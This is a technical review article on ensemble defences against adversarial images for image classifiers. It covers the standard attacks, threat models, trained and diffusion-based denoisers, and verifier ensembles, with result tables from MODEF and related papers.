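# Ensemble defences against adversarial images: denoising the input and verifying the prediction

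## Adversarial images and what the attacker is assumed to know

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "dog" or "airplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Researchers have known since the early 2010s how to make a network return a different label, often with high confidence, by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial image. An ensemble defence protects a classifier, called the target model, by adding several other models. Denoisers try to clean the picture before classification, and verifiers, which are further classifiers for the same task, check the label afterwards. The system then returns a corrected label or rejects the picture.

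### What makes an image adversarial

A classifier turns an image $x$ into $K$ scores, one for each class, and its answer $C_x$ is the class with the highest score. The scores are usually probabilities, and the highest one is the classifier's confidence. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, whose system MODEF serves as the main worked example below, write the attacker's problem as

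$$\min \|x-x'\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{x'}=y^*,\; C_{x'}\neq C_x .$$

Here $x$ is the benign (unaltered) image, $x'$ is the altered copy, and the difference between them is the perturbation. The label $y^*$ can be any wrong label in an untargeted attack, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses it beforehand. Chow and colleagues test two extremes of targeted attack, in which $y^*$ is either the runner-up class for the benign image ("most likely") or the class with the lowest score ("least likely"). Many attacks loosen the formula by setting a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the perturbation and accepting any misclassification within it.

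The subscript $p$ specifies how the perturbation's size is measured. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation can be small by one measure and large by another. On the small colour photographs that Chow and colleagues used, one attack altered nearly every pixel by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four brightness steps out of 255. Another altered one pixel in a hundred, but some of those by 0.58. These measures only approximate human perception, and the approximation can fail. The same researchers dropped one attack from their tests on handwritten digits because people could no longer read the altered digits.

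### The attacks

Most of the attacks in the later results use the gradient of the target model's loss, a number for each pixel that gives the direction in which changing the pixel would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathrm{Loss}(x, l_x)\bigr),$$

where $l_x$ is the correct label, so that every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips the image after each one so that the total change stays within $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop, usually from a random starting point within the budget. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the image crosses it. The Jacobian-based saliency map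 attack (JSMA) looks for the few pixels with the most influence on the chosen class and alters only those.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) is slower and generally stronger. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, which for a target class $t$ is

$$\ell(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -m\Bigr),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The penalty falls until class $t$ leads every other class by the margin $m$. After that only the size of the perturbation counts. (Papers usually write the margin as kappa. It has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement between models that these defences use to pick their teams.) The attack comes in three versions, CW₀, CW₂ and CW∞, one for each measure of size. In the MODEF experiments on colour photographs FGSM needed a tenth of a second per image and CW₀ more than seven minutes.

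### Why an attack on one model often fools another

An image that misleads one classifier often misleads a second one, even when the two have different architectures and training data. Researchers call this transferability, and a transfer attack exploits it by computing the perturbation on one model and using it on another. Transfer occurs partly because models trained for the same task come to rely on similar features. A network computes weighted sums of an image's pixels, so a perturbation that lines up with the weights changes those sums a great deal. If a second network has learned similar weights, its sums change too. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) names this alignment between perturbation and weights as one of the factors linked to transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related networks, such as a smaller and a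 larger one from the same family, and attributes it to their nearly identical feature extractors.

Two models with the same accuracy can draw the boundaries between classes in different places, so a perturbation just large enough to cross one model's boundary may not cross the other's. Chow and colleagues found that one CW attack on their digit classifier transferred to one verifier 61 per cent of the time and to another 2 per cent of the time. An attacker can raise the margin $m$ to push the image further past the boundary, which tends to improve transfer but requires a larger perturbation.

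Untargeted attacks transfer between models more readily than targeted ones. In *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) add that even when an image misleads several models, they seldom choose the same wrong label. Ensemble defences depend on this. If the verifiers keep the right label, they can outvote the target model, and if they choose different wrong labels, their disagreement reveals the attack.

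It is less clear how far one can rely on transfer results, because they depend on the pair of models tested. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the success of a transfer attack depended heavily on what the two detectors had in common, including shared pretraining. It warned that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the detectors rather than robustness in the model under attack. A verifier that withstands images made on one target model could therefore fail against images made on another.

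### From detectors to cross-layer ensembles

Ensembles used disagreement among their members to detect adversarial images before later systems combined this with denoising. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that FGSM tends to push images of a given class towards only a few wrong classes. They trained "specialist" networks on such groups of easily confused classes and one generalist on all classes. If the generalist and every specialist responsible for a class voted for it, the ensemble chose that class. Otherwise it averaged the predictions of all its members, which gave a low confidence and marked the image as suspect. A few months later, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker who took the ensemble into account could find small perturbations on which all its members agreed.

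*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) works on the input instead. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, trained only on benign images. A detector rejects any image that the autoencoder reproduces badly, since it presumably lies far from normal images. A reformer passes the remaining images through an autoencoder, a step intended to remove the perturbation, and gives the output to the target model. MagNet could thus already repair or reject images, though only one classifier assigned the labels. Feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) compares the target model's prediction for the original image with its predictions for simplified copies, for example with fewer colours or some smoothing, and rejects the image if they differ by more than a threshold.

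In 2019 and 2020 a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology combined a team of denoisers on the input with a team of verifiers on the output, and called the result a cross-layer ensemble. MODEF uses trained denoisers and was built for two small benchmarks, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's ten classes of colour photographs. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the trained denoisers with ordinary image operations such as rotation and median smoothing, and moves to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. XEnsemble, from *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020), extends the approach to pictures that belong to none of the target model's classes.

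All three systems process an image in roughly the same way. Beforehand, the defender assembles a pool of denoisers and a pool of verifiers, uses kappa to measure how much pairs of models agree beyond chance, and prefers teams whose members agree little. When an image arrives, the denoisers produce several cleaned copies of it. In the fullest version, every copy goes to every verifier on the team, so $k$ copies and $n$ verifiers give $k \times n$ predictions. A voting rule combines these into one label, or rejects the image if the predictions disagree too much. By design, MODEF can also draw a different team for each image so that an attacker cannot know which models will vote, although its denoisers stayed fixed in the experiments.

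### Four levels of attacker

How hard such a system is to beat depends on what the attacker can get hold of.

| Attacker | Works from | Knowledge of the defence | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | the unprotected target model, gradients included | none | zero-knowledge, black-box |
| Surrogate-building | models of the attacker's own | often its type, but not its parameters | limited-knowledge, transfer-based, black-box, grey-box |
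| Querying | answers from the protected system | none needed | score-based, decision-based, black-box, grey-box |
| Fully informed | every part of the protected system | complete | perfect-knowledge, white-box |

The oblivious attacker runs FGSM or CW on the target model as if it were undefended. This is already a transfer attack against the verifiers, because the perturbation is fitted to the target model and the verifiers are different networks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the oblivious attacker the weakest threat model and expect any defence to withstand it.

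A surrogate model is one that the attacker owns and uses in place of the model under attack. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the attacker knows how the defender trained the system and trains a surrogate the same way, on separate data of similar size and quality. The attacker then uses full access to the surrogate to create adversarial images and sends them to the real system. Attackers can also attack several surrogates at once, since an image that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead a model the attacker has never seen.

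In a query attack, the attacker needs no model of their own. They submit an image, read the answer, adjust the image and try again. In a score-based attack, the system returns probabilities, so the attacker can see whether a change helped. In a decision-based attack, the system returns only the final label. The attacker may start, for example, by blending a picture of a cat with one of a bird and searching for the point at which the label flips, and the attack can take tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, also describes hybrid attacks that start from a surrogate model and refine the image with queries.

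A fully informed attacker can treat the denoisers, target model and verifiers as one large classifier and attack that. Meng and Chen concede that adversarial images exist for any imperfect classifier, including a defended one. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Full knowledge allows the most direct kind, but an attacker with surrogates or query access can also adapt.

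The four levels are not strictly ordered by how much the attacker knows. The oblivious attacker has the target model's exact gradients, which a surrogate-builder may lack, but the surrogate-builder may know about a defence that the oblivious attacker does not. For this reason, the 2021 review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* keeps knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence on separate scales.

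Much of the literature does not separate the two, and "black-box" is the term used least consistently. Meng and Chen use it for an attacker who knows everything about the target model but not the parameters of the defence. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) uses it for an attacker who is unaware of the ensemble and attacks an ordinary network instead. Carlini and Wagner use it for attacks that go through a substitute model. The 2021 review uses it for access only to a model's inputs and outputs, which describes the querying attacker. "Grey-box" is used just as inconsistently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) applies it to query attacks and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" for transfer attacks.

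MODEF's results concern the oblivious attacker, although its title calls the attacks black-box. Chow and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has access only to the target model's prediction interface, which sounds like the querying attacker. In their experiments, however, they computed the adversarial images on the target model itself, using the standard forms of FGSM, DeepFool, CW and JSMA, which need the model's gradients. None of the attacks took the denoisers or verifiers into account. Wei and Liu state the same arrangement more explicitly in XEnsemble, where the attacker has white-box access to the target model and no knowledge of the defence. They describe this as the common scenario in papers that propose defences.

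### Counting successes

Suppose a defence receives 100 adversarial images. It returns the correct label for 80, rejects 12 as suspicious and gives a wrong label to the remaining 8. Its repair rate is 80 per cent and its flag rate is 12 per cent. The Georgia Tech papers call these the prevention success rate (PSR) and the detection success rate (TSR). Their sum, 92 per cent, is the defence success rate (DSR). Meng and Chen had already counted both correct labels and rejections of adversarial images as correct decisions.

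The Georgia Tech papers count a rejected adversarial image as a false positive if the system would have labelled it correctly had it let the image through. If 5 of the 12 rejected images are false positives of this kind, they are still part of the 12 and should not be added or subtracted again. By the papers' wording, the flag rate covers only images that the defence could not repair, which would exclude the 5, but the published figures do not fit that reading. For one attack on digits, Chow and colleagues give their denoising team a repair rate of 0.02, a flag rate of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.55. These add up to 1.5, but they could not exceed 1 if each rate covered a separate group of images. For someone running the system, false positives on benign images matter more. These are unaltered pictures that the system would have labelled correctly but rejects.

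A defence success rate means little without the figure for benign images, since a system that rejected every picture would score 100 per cent. The rate also counts a refusal and a correct label equally. Wei and colleagues object to defences that only detect attacks because a self-driving car, for instance, cannot stop working whenever an input looks suspicious. The rate can also be above zero without any defence. Chow and colleagues ran each attack on 100 images that the target model had classified correctly and kept the failed attempts in the count. On digits, FGSM succeeded only 46 times, so the undefended model would have scored 54 per cent.

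## Training denoisers to remove the perturbation

Chow and colleagues train MODEF's denoisers on benign images with random noise added, using no adversarial images. Each denoiser is a small neural network that learns to remove the noise. They hope it will also remove perturbations added by an attacker.

### How a denoising autoencoder learns

Unlike MagNet's autoencoders, which reproduce their own input, a denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of an image and has to produce the undamaged original. Training repeats four steps:

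1. Corrupt a benign image $x$ at random to get a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$, for instance by adding a small random number to every pixel.
2. Pass $\tilde{x}$ through an encoder $f_\theta$, a stack of network layers that turns the image into a (usually smaller) set of numbers.
3. Pass those numbers through a decoder $g_{\theta'}$, which builds an image of the original size from them.
4. Compare the result with $x$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ to reduce the difference.

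Over $N$ training images, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\bigl(x_i,\, g_{\theta'}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i))\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(\|\theta\|_F^2 + \|\theta'\|_F^2\bigr).$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two images, and MODEF uses the Euclidean distance. The second term adds up the squares of all the weights to discourage large ones, but with MODEF's $\lambda$ of $10^{-9}$ it has almost no influence. The formula doesn't use class labels. Because the network's target is the clean original, it has to learn what images usually look like and can't just copy its input. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the denoiser processes each incoming image without adding noise.

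### Why removing noise might undo an attack

A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, and almost every way of filling them in looks like static. A common assumption is that recognisable images lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025; a different pair from the Wei and Liu of XEnsemble) cites an estimate of about 30 dimensions for a set of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Random noise nearly always moves an image off such a surface, because so few directions run along it. A network that removes noise therefore has to learn to move images back to the surface. Chow and colleagues regard an attack as another process that moves an image off the surface, so the same network should be able to reverse it.

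If images had only two pixels, and both were equally bright in every natural image, the natural images would lie on a diagonal line. If an attacker changed (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7), a good denoiser would return something near (0.6, 0.6), the closest point on the line. This would remove the part of the change perpendicular to the line but leave the part along it, because that part looks like an ordinary difference between two natural images.

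For Gaussian noise there is a formula for the direction of this correction. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, a paper on a later kind of denoiser, give it as

$$D(x) \approx x + \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the denoised image, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $p_\sigma(x)$ describes how common an image like $x$ is among noisy natural images. The gradient points towards more common images, and the denoiser moves $x$ that way.

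This can fail in at least two ways. First, as in the two-pixel case, a denoiser may leave in place whatever part of a perturbation runs along the surface, and that part may be enough to keep the wrong label. Second, Chow and colleagues concede, citing earlier work by Alain and Bengio, that the corrections may not point towards the surface for images far from it, because few such images appeared in training. The distance at which the corrections become unreliable depends on the noise used in training.

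### MODEF's denoisers and how they did

Chow and colleagues list three ways to make denoisers differ: change the noise, the network or its training settings, or the distance $d$, for example to one that compares how images look as a whole instead of pixel by pixel. Their experiments vary only the noise. For each dataset they trained one denoiser on Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and one on salt-and-pepper noise, which overwrites scattered pixels with black or white. The salt-and-pepper noise altered a tenth of the pixels. The Gaussian noise had a strength of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. If those figures are standard deviations, they are close to the largest pixel change that FGSM made on each dataset, 0.30 and 0.016.

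The MNIST denoiser has five convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and halves the image's width and height midway through. The CIFAR-10 denoiser has three convolutional layers and no halving step, so it doesn't compress the image as autoencoders are usually said to do. Each layer has at most three filters, so both networks are tiny, with only a few hundred weights each. Training ran for 100 passes through the data on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10.

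The table gives the percentage repair rate for each denoiser used alone in front of the target model. "Most" and "least" refer to attacks that target the most likely and least likely wrong classes.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Gaussian | MNIST, salt-and-pepper | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54 | 82 | 40 | 14 | 19 | 34 |
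| BIM | 8 | 71 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 50 |
| CW∞, most | 0 | 94 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 67 |
| CW∞, least | 0 | 99 | 2 | 0 | 83 | 85 |
| DeepFool | – | – | – | 0 | 64 | 78 |
| CW₂, most | 0 | 89 | 14 | 0 | 42 | 75 |
| CW₂, least | 0 | 83 | 12 | 0 | 87 | 90 |
| CW₀, most | 0 | 28 | 63 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| CW₀, least | 0 | 41 | 68 | 0 | 21 | 70 |
| JSMA, most | 7 | 82 | 94 | 0 | 40 | 77 |
| JSMA, least | 47 | 65 | 81 | 0 | 32 | 71 |
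| Average | 12 | 73 | 38 | 2 | 39 | 66 |

On MNIST, how well a denoiser works depends on the noise it was trained on. The Gaussian denoiser does best against attacks that spread their changes over many pixels. It repairs 99 per cent of the images from one Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 28 per cent from another, CW₀, which drastically changes a small number of pixels. The salt-and-pepper denoiser works better against CW₀ and JSMA, whose altered pixels resemble its training noise, but is nearly useless against CW∞. It also lowers the target model's accuracy on FGSM images from 54 to 40 per cent.

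On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the salt-and-pepper denoiser does better than the Gaussian one against all eleven attacks, probably because Gaussian noise of 0.01 is so faint that a network can do well in training by changing its input very little. The accuracy on benign images fits this explanation. The target model labels 94.84 per cent of them correctly without a denoiser, 93.04 per cent with the Gaussian denoiser and 88.35 per cent with the salt-and-pepper one. The better denoiser thus lowers benign accuracy by six and a half percentage points, which is a lot for a system that mostly receives benign images. On MNIST, Chow and colleagues report 99.43 per cent for both denoisers, the same as the undefended accuracy. An exact match to two decimal places would be surprising, because both networks alter every image.

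No denoiser that Chow and colleagues tried worked against every attack, and this is their case for using a team.

### Filters that need no training

XEnsemble and its ImageNet predecessor use ordinary image operations instead. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours in a small window. Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area. Rotation turns the picture by a few degrees, which shifts the perturbation relative to the network's filters. Colour-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to a coarser scale, with 16 levels at 4 bits and only black and white at 1 bit. Wei and Liu put each operation in front of the target model, with the following results in per cent.

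| Filter | CIFAR-10, benign accuracy | CIFAR-10, repair rate | ImageNet, benign accuracy | ImageNet, repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 2 | 69.5 | 1 |
| Median, 2×2 window | 89.3 | 72 | 65.0 | 62 |
| Median, 3×3 window | 75.0 | 69 | 61.0 | 64 |
| Non-local means (strong setting) | 90.8 | 45 | 66.5 | 48 |
| Rotation by −9° | 85.3 | 53 | 63.5 | 66 |
| Rotation by 6° | 84.9 | 47 | 68.0 | 67 |
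| Colour depth, 4 bits | 93.1 | 35 | 69.5 | 35 |
| Colour depth, 1 bit | 21.1 | 16 | 24.0 | 27 |

For the 3×3 median on CIFAR-10, Wei and Liu report an average of 62.6 per cent, but the eleven results in that row average 68.9. The benign accuracy figures include images that the target model gets wrong even without a filter, while the attack figures, as in the MODEF tests, are based only on images that it gets right.

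MODEF's trained denoiser repairs fewer adversarial images on CIFAR-10 than a simple median filter. MODEF and XEnsemble protect the same type of network, with the same benign accuracy, and share ten of their eleven attacks. On those ten, the 2×2 median filter repairs 75 per cent of the images on average and MODEF's salt-and-pepper denoiser 65 per cent. The median filter also lowers benign accuracy slightly less. Most of its lead comes from CW₀, where it repairs about 85 per cent of the images, because the median of a small window ignores a single extreme pixel. Non-local means and 4-bit colour repair almost none of the CW₀ images. MODEF's denoiser has only a few hundred weights, and a much larger network might well beat the median filter.

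The effect of a filter also depends on image size. A 3×3 median filter removes so much detail from CIFAR-10's 32×32 images that benign accuracy falls by 20 points, compared with 8.5 points on the larger ImageNet images. Rotation by 6 degrees is the best single filter on ImageNet but among the weaker ones on CIFAR-10. Rotation is also the fastest. Wei and colleagues report 0.19 seconds to rotate a colour image, 6 seconds for a median filter and 59 seconds for non-local means. These times are long for such simple operations, so the ratios between them are probably more informative than the absolute values.

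Both filters and trained denoisers tend to do better against Carlini–Wagner attacks that target the least likely class. MODEF's Gaussian denoiser repairs 83 per cent of the CW∞ images when the target is the least likely class and 21 per cent when it is the second most likely. Wei and Liu suggest that targeting the least likely class requires larger perturbations, which are easier to remove. Another reason may be that the benign image already resembles the second most likely class more than any other wrong class, so even a small remainder of the perturbation is enough to keep the wrong label.

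### Denoisers trained on the classifier's features

A denoiser trained to minimise pixel error gives every pixel equal weight, although some pixels affect a classifier's output more than others. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) showed how much this matters on ImageNet in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained two denoisers on pixel error to protect the Inception v3 network. One was a convolutional autoencoder, which passes the whole picture through a narrow middle layer. The other was a U-net, which adds connections that carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. Their U-net predicts only the noise and subtracts it from the input.

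The U-net had a far lower pixel error than the autoencoder. Attacks that changed pixels by up to 4 brightness steps left the images at an average distance of 0.018 from the originals. The U-net reduced this to 0.014, and the autoencoder doubled it to 0.036. Yet the classifier labelled 51 per cent of the autoencoder's outputs correctly and only 20 per cent of the U-net's, compared with 14.5 per cent without a defence. The autoencoder's blurring did, however, lower accuracy on benign images from 76.7 to 58.3 per cent, while the U-net kept it at 75.3.

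To find out why the cleaner images did worse, Liao and colleagues followed them through the classifier. At each layer $l$ they measured the relative change

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where $f_l$ is the layer's output, $x$ the benign image and $x_p$ the attacked or denoised one. What the U-net had left of the perturbation was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer the change was almost as large as for an adversarial image that had gone through no denoiser. Random noise did not grow like this. Liao and colleagues call the growth error amplification.

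Their remedy was to keep the U-net and change the loss to

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image and $f_l$ is now a layer near the top of the classifier. The classifier's own weights stay fixed during training. The denoiser learns to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the benign one, and the pixels may end up wherever they like. With the raw class scores as the layer, accuracy rose to 75 per cent for the same attacks and to 69 per cent for perturbations of up to 16 steps, while benign accuracy stayed at 76.2.

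The cleaned images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes part of the perturbation and also adds changes that help the classifier. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a different network, a ResNet, nearly as well as one trained for that network (72 against 73 per cent at 16 steps). It also worked on classes it had not seen in training.

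Unlike MODEF's denoisers, these networks train on adversarial images, in this case 210,000 made with FGSM and its iterative version. The tests used the same two attacks, so the high figures are weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar ones. The tests also assume an oblivious attacker, and *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) later produced adversarial images against the denoiser and classifier combined. Still, the method won a 2017 defence competition with 107 teams, in which other competitors supplied the attacks. The winning entry gave each of four classifiers its own denoiser and averaged their scores, which comes close to a cross-layer ensemble.

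### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise of every strength, from barely visible to total. Image generators use such models to turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use one as a denoiser under the name DiffPure. They first add noise to the incoming image $x_a$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\; \epsilon ,$$

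where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the time $t^*$ goes from 0 to 1. Then they run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. Each small step removes a little noise in the direction given by the gradient formula above, and mixes in a little fresh randomness. The classifier receives the result.

Adding noise to an image helps to clean it because the noise swamps the perturbation and makes the image resemble those the network was trained to denoise. A plain autoencoder lacks this advantage when a perturbation looks unlike its training noise. Nie and colleagues prove that benign and adversarial images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise grows. The noise also erases image content, so $t^*$ has to stay small. On CIFAR-10, benign accuracy was 91 per cent at $t^* = 0.075$ and 89 per cent at $t^* = 0.1$.

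Their second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the benign image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|x_a - x\| + C_1\,\gamma(t^*) + C_2\,\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\,.$$

The first term on the right is the size of the attacker's perturbation. The other two grow with $t^*$ because $\gamma$ increases while $C_1$ and $C_2$ stay fixed. The right-hand side is never smaller than the size of the perturbation, so the theorem does not guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the original.

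Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification usually moves an image further from the benign original. On CIFAR-10 the average distance rose from 1.1 before purification to 3.6 after it, and a measure of visual similarity fell. They argue that the diffusion model compresses differences between images. If the random noise is the same on every run, slightly different versions of an image come out much closer together than they went in, so a small perturbation is less able to move the image across a class boundary. The compression mainly shrinks changes that leave the surface of natural images and largely preserves changes along it, as in the two-pixel example. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers seldom restore the original. Diffusion purifiers alter a benign image considerably, while simple filters barely change it.

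DiffPure still works very well against the oblivious attacker. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a strong bundle of standard attacks, on the undefended classifier and gave the resulting images to the defended one. Accuracy rose from 0 to 89.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 67.0 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as on benign images. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were up to 8 brightness steps, twice as many as FGSM used in the MODEF experiments. DiffPure has since become the standard diffusion defence for images, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), though attackers who compute gradients through the whole denoising chain can break it.

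DiffPure's main drawback for everyday use is that it is slow. In tests by Nie and colleagues, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.6 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet, at a higher noise level, classification took 276 times as long. The time grows in proportion to $t^*$, because every small step requires a pass through a large network.

Later methods adjust the amount of noise added or guide the reverse process. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes sample-specific noise injection, which sets $t^*$ for each input using the size of the gradient that the diffusion model estimates there. Methods such as GDMP and MimicDiffusion use guidance, which *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes as the current focus of research. Nguyen and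 colleagues point out that guidance from a classifier can backfire, because the adversarial image has already misled the classifier, which may then steer the purification further towards the wrong class.

NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure. Heavy noise can cause purification error, in which the reverse process produces a clean picture of the wrong class. NADD therefore corrects the image along the way to keep the result within a ring around the original. The outer edge keeps the result close enough to preserve the content. The inner edge is needed because an adversarial image sits near a class boundary, so much of its immediate neighbourhood belongs to the wrong class. NADD also uses a faster type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. On the same modern graphics processor, an ImageNet picture took 1.08 seconds with NADD, 4.13 seconds with DiffPure and 47 seconds with a method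 that runs the diffusion eight times.

### Several purified copies of one image

MODEF's autoencoders always return the same output for the same input, so an ensemble of them requires training several networks. A diffusion purifier draws new noise on every run, so one network can produce as many different denoised copies of an image as the defender has time to compute.

Purified copies of the same image differ a great deal. Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly and found an average correlation of only 0.22 between the directions in which it moved. When they fixed the noise and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the purifier's randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

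They did not test whether a vote over such copies repairs more images, and mistakes in labelling different copies are not necessarily independent. A vote should help with purification error, since a run that drifts into the wrong class can be outvoted by runs that did not. It should help less with any part of the perturbation that runs along the surface, because every copy is likely to retain some of it. The copies also share one network and its training data, whereas MODEF's two MNIST denoisers fail on different attacks because they trained on different noise. Making ten copies one after another at NADD's speed would take about eleven seconds per ImageNet picture, not counting verification.

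## Collecting or training classifiers to check the answer

A verifier is a second classifier for the same task. It can help correct the target model's label only on images it classifies correctly, so the defender has to find or train classifiers that misclassify different images than the target model does.

### Accuracy and disagreement as filters

MODEF's verifiers are classifiers trained on the same data as the target model. Chow and colleagues write that a defender can obtain them by varying the architecture, training settings or training images, or by saving versions of one network at different points in a training run. For their own verifiers, they downloaded trained models that other people had published.

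They then apply an accuracy filter, which keeps only models whose accuracy on benign images is close to the target model's, and a diversity filter, which uses kappa to keep teams whose members tend to make different errors.

The diversity filter would be risky on its own, because a model that is often wrong disagrees with all the other models. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 target model is 94.5 per cent accurate, but their pool contains two small networks with accuracies of 78 and 74.6 per cent. Of all the three-model teams that include the target model, the one with the lowest kappa contains the 74.6 per cent network.

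MODEF's own pools are more even in accuracy. On MNIST, the target model is a seven-layer convolutional network with 99.43 per cent accuracy, and the ten verifiers range from 97.6 to 99.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the target is a DenseNet with 94.84 per cent accuracy, and the ten verifiers range from 90.6 to 97.3 per cent. Six of the CIFAR-10 verifiers are ResNets (networks with shortcut connections between layers) that differ mainly in depth, from 20 to 152 layers. Two more, ResNeXt and WideResNet, are variants of the same design. The same adversarial images often fool closely related networks, so these ten verifiers probably provide far fewer than ten independent checks.

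For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues protect a MobileNet, a compact network for phones that labels 69.5 per cent of benign images correctly. Its four verifiers are VGG-16 (67 per cent), VGG-19 (68), ResNet-50 (67) and Inception v3 (73.5). The two VGG networks differ by only three layers.

### How often attacks carry over to a verifier

Chow and colleagues generated adversarial images with ten attacks on the MNIST target model and gave them to each verifier. The table lists the verifiers from most to least accurate on benign images, with all figures in per cent. The transfer columns cover the images that misled the target model. Any wrong label counts as a transfer for the two untargeted attacks, FGSM and BIM, but only the attacker's chosen label counts for the eight targeted attacks. The last column gives the share of all attacked images that the verifier labelled correctly, averaged over the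 ten attacks.

| Verifier | Benign accuracy | FGSM transfer | BIM transfer | Targeted transfer, average | Transfer, all ten attacks | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 99.5 | 83 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 37 |
| VGG | 99.5 | 70 | 71 | 20 | 30 | 48 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.4 | 76 | 78 | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| MobileNet | 99.3 | 76 | 83 | 13 | 26 | 48 |
| CNN-5 | 99.2 | 72 | 79 | 17 | 28 | 65 |
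| CNN-6 | 99.2 | 74 | 68 | 14 | 26 | 72 |
| LeNet | 98.8 | 74 | 61 | 14 | 25 | 62 |
| CNN-4 | 98.6 | 63 | 61 | 12 | 22 | 68 |
| Support vector machine | 98.3 | 57 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 88 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.6 | 67 | 61 | 8 | 19 | 73 |

On average, attacks carry over to a single verifier between 10 and 37 per cent of the time. But FGSM misleads every verifier on more than half of the images that misled the target model, and BIM does the same to all of them except the support vector machine.

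The low figures for targeted attacks are partly due to how they are counted. When the Carlini–Wagner attack CW∞ targeted the least likely class, VGG gave 15 per cent of the images the attacker's label and only 3 per cent the correct one. The other 82 per cent received a different wrong label. Such answers may still reveal an attack, but they do not provide the correct label.

Chow and colleagues show all ten verifiers' answers for one handwritten 4, and the answers vary greatly with the attack. After a CW₂ attack, nine verifiers still classified the image as a 4. After a BIM attack, none did, and nine classified it as a 9, as the target model did. No voting rule could have recovered the correct label from those answers, and few would have flagged the image.

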